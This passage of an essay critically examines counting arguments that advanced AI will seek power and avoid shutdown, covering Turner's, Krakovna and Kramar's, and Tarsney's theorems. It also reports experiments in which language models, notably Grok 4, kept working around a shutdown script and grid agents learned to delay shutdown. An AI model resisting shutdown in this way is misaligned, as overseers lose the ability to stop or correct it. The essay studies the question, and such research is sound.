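An essay posted online in 2026 used Bertrand's chords to make the general point. Its author argued that counting the possible goals of a superintelligent AI means projecting complicated minds onto a simpler space, which can distort proportions, just as some world maps make Greenland look almost as large as Africa. Like a random chord, a "random" AI is not well defined until we describe the process that produces it.

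One commenter replied that the choice of description hardly matters here, because friendly goals will take up a tiny part of almost any space we choose unless someone deliberately builds in very specific information. The author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments" and said it was open to the same objection.

We can test the reply with a simple model. Suppose that a goal is friendly only if it gets 20 separate things right.

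| Assumption about the 20 things | Probability that all are right |
|---|---|
| Each is right with probability 1/2, independently | about 1 in 1,050,000 |
| One success rate, uniform between 0 and 1, applies to all | 1/21 ≈ 0.048 |
| Each is right with probability 0.9, independently | 0.122 |

In the middle row, a system that is good at learning one human value is probably good at learning the others. Friendly goals are a minority in all three rows, so the commenter is right that the conclusion doesn't depend on one peculiar description. But the probabilities differ by a factor of more than 100,000, and the disagreement over AI risk is largely about how big they are. If we describe the AI by a single feature, whether it does what its users want, indifference gives a probability of 1/2. The commenter would probably call that description unnatural, but it may be quite a good one for a system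 that people have trained to follow instructions.

The reply also depends on nearly all the other goals being dangerous. Any particular dangerous goal with 20 requirements of its own is as rare as the friendly one in the table's first row. Instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals lead to the same harmful behaviour, could support the reply, but we would still have to decide how to measure the set of goals that lead to that behaviour.

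The author's best argument is a comparison with biology. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction would give it legs. Yet legs are common among the intelligent animals that evolved, because natural selection doesn't draw sequences at random. The commenter largely accepted that the process matters. Purely as an illustration, the commenter gave a randomly chosen superintelligent network about a 1 in 10<sup>9,999</sup> chance of being friendly, one built from a model trained on human data about 20 percent, and one with further training perhaps 50 percent. If information about training can change the estimate that much, the initial count adds almost nothing to the forecast.

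The two ended up fairly close in their views. The author accepted that counting gives some evidence, but less the further the counted space is from how developers train these systems. That position seems better than Belrose and Pope's claim that such arguments provide no evidence.

### Turner's warnings about his own theorems

Turner now severely criticizes using his theorems to predict how trained systems will behave. In May 2023 he added a note to two of his posts about the theorems, saying that the posts' narrow technical claims were correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. He has since written that a mistaken picture of reinforcement learning led him to misdirect thousands of hours to proving results about power-seeking.

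In many current training methods, the system takes an action, and software then adjusts the network's parameters to make that action more likely if the reward was higher than expected and less likely if it was lower. The size of the adjustment also depends on the reward. This procedure does not require the finished network to represent the reward or try to maximize it, so a distribution over reward functions is not a distribution over the goals of trained agents, whichever measure we use.

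*The Veto Variable* (2026) views the theorems more favourably and says researchers have proven or measured power-seeking wherever proof and measurement are currently possible. It still accepts that Turner's warning applies to these results, and leaves open whether the most advanced trained systems internally represent shutdown as a cost.

Turner recommends his later work with Tadepalli as more realistic. They drop the assumption that agents are optimal and consider a range of decision procedures, including random and learned choices. They call a procedure retargetable if permuting its parameters can move its choice from one set of outcomes to another, and they prove that retargetability is enough for a tendency to seek power. The parameters can be the rewards developers use in training, so the theorem can apply to a trained system that has no reward function of its own. But developers choose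 those rewards for a purpose, and the bound with *c* applies to their choices as well.

### Goals compatible with training

We could start with only the reward functions that fit an agent's behaviour in training, rather than all of them. Krakovna and Kramar (2023, *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*) define the training-compatible goal set as the reward functions for which the agent's actions are optimal in every state it visited during training. They assume that the agent has learned a reward function drawn uniformly from this set.

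Their example is CoinRun, a game whose training levels always have a coin at the end. Rewarding the coin and rewarding the end of the level both fit the training data. When experimenters placed the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new state where it can shut down or carry on, and from which it can't reach any state it saw in training. The proof has three steps:

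1. Shutdown pays its reward once. A surviving state to which the agent can keep returning pays its reward *V* times, counting later visits at a discount, and *V* is greater than 1 if the agent is patient enough.
2. If shutdown is optimal and no reward is negative, the shutdown reward must be higher than the reward of any such surviving state. Exchanging the two rewards therefore makes survival better.
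3. The agent saw neither state during training, so the reward function is still compatible with training after the exchange.

With *n* surviving states of this kind, at least *n*/(*n*+1) of the compatible goals make the agent avoid shutdown.

The training-compatible set is infinite, so "uniformly" again requires a measure. The argument works for any measure, uniform or not, under which exchanging the rewards of two unseen states leaves the probability unchanged. It therefore still works if all rewards are put on a different scale, as long as none of them becomes negative.

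That last condition matters a great deal. Suppose the discount rate is 0.9 and the agent can stay in any of the surviving states, so that each pays its reward the equivalent of 10 times. With independent uniform rewards, shutdown is optimal with the following probabilities:

| Surviving states | Rewards between 0 and 1 | Rewards between −1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 9 | 10<sup>−10</sup> | 0.651 |
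| 99 | 10<sup>−101</sup> | 0.100 |

The two columns differ only by a constant that the agent stops receiving when it shuts down. If every state has negative reward, the agent will often choose the shortest path to shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar list nonnegative rewards among their simplifying assumptions, along with patience, a finite environment, a new situation cut off from the training states, a learned goal and the uniform draw. They would like to see future work on how likely these assumptions are to hold.

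In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects to the uniform draw because it implies that training places no constraint on an agent's values in states it has never visited. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would then be as likely as not to steal an unattended albino snake, and even more likely to do something wrong if there were more ways to do wrong. Thorstad argues that current systems learn features such as theft and danger, which they can recognize in new situations. An agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests could then honour one it hasn't met before.

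Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that what an agent learned in training makes it shut down in the new situation, and that otherwise its goal is drawn uniformly in the way Krakovna and Kramar describe. With nine surviving states, the probability that it avoids shutdown is at least 0.09. With 99, it is at least 0.099, and adding more states can never raise it above 0.1. The prediction therefore depends almost entirely on the 90 percent figure, which would have to come from evidence about training.

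CoinRun supports both sides to some extent. The agent learned something its designers hadn't intended, which is the possibility that concerns Krakovna and Kramar. But a uniform draw would give most agents an arbitrary preference among the unseen states, whereas this agent ran to the end of the level, a recognizable continuation of what worked in training. Training seems to leave a few natural candidates, and most permutations of the rewards for unseen states aren't among them.

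### Agents with random goals

Tarsney doesn't connect his symmetric distribution over goals to training. He compares positions by the lotteries over outcomes that an agent could bring about from each. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, an agent that maximizes expected utility can't do worse there, whatever it wants. Some agents will want one of the extra lotteries, so a random agent is more likely to choose that position than the other. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes prefers that position.

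He applies this to survival. A dead agent can't affect anything, so a living one could usually get the same results by doing nothing. With some idealization, survival therefore offers every result that death does and usually more, so no agent strictly prefers death. This argument requires no measure over goals, but it assumes that the agent cares only about the results and not about being switched off as such. In the shutdown example, the shutdown state has its own reward, which a surviving agent can't obtain, and some reward functions favour shutdown.

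Most real choices involve giving up some possibilities to gain others, so the distribution matters again. Tarsney's proof that no measure of power can rank every pair of options compares two options. The first lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the others equally likely. The second lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The table shows the expected utilities when there are ten outcomes.

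| Agent's utilities | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for one outcome, 1 for the other nine | 1 | 11/12 |
| 1 for one outcome, 0 for the other nine | 1/9 | 1/4 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection against the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Both kinds of utility function treat the outcomes symmetrically, and Tarsney's remaining conditions allow distributions arbitrarily close to either kind. To predict the choice, we need to know which kind of agent is more common.

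Tarsney says that he has given no reason to regard the goals of actual AI systems as random, and that those systems may turn out to have values that predictably discourage them from seeking power. He also thinks the exact probability matters less than one might expect, because even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. That is a fair point about risk, but a 50 percent estimate would still need support from facts about training, because his theorems describe agents whose goals nobody has shaped.

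### Experiments on systems that people have built

To test the theorems directly, experimenters would draw many reward functions from a stated distribution, train an agent on each and record how often the agents keep their options open. The experiments closest to this design each lack part of it.

In computer chess, Beal and Smith studied programs that assign random values to positions. Although these values contain no information about chess, programs that searched more deeply consistently beat those that searched less deeply. A program that looks for the highest random number is more likely to find it behind a move that leads to many further positions, and having many moves available is an advantage in real chess. The experiment shows that the counting effect can occur in working software whose values are random. However, it involved no training, and Belrose and Pope, as well as Thorstad,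 think training makes the difference.

Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) that tested 13 language models on a list of maths problems. Partway through, the model received a message that its next request for a problem would run a script to shut it down. The experimenters counted the model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the experimenters instructed the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When they told the models that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent.

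Schlatter and colleagues varied the instructions, not the reward functions, so their resistance rates don't estimate an optimality probability. Adding an instruction to allow shutdown barely changed the number of ways to continue, yet GPT-5 went from resisting in most runs to never resisting. Google DeepMind researchers also found that three leading models stopped resisting when the instructions explained how to carry out the shutdown. Thorstad finds the initial resistance unsurprising, because the models had been told to complete a task. He concludes that we should hesitate to treat the study as strong evidence that models resist when both the request and the reasons for it are clear. Notably, Grok 4 still resisted in most runs when clearly instructed to allow shutdown.

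Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) did change the reward used in training. Their agents collect coins on a grid and can press a button that delays shutdown, which ends the game. In one example, the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. Agents trained in the standard way often learn to press it, because a longer game lets them collect more coins. Cullen and colleagues used a reward designed to make agents choose at random between the possible lengths and collect as many coins as they can within each. The trained agents came close to doing both. Thorstad complains that such an agent would still choose the short game about half the time even if the long one offered vastly more coins. The grid offers the same options in both kinds of training, and the designers' choice of reward determines how often the agent delays shutdown.
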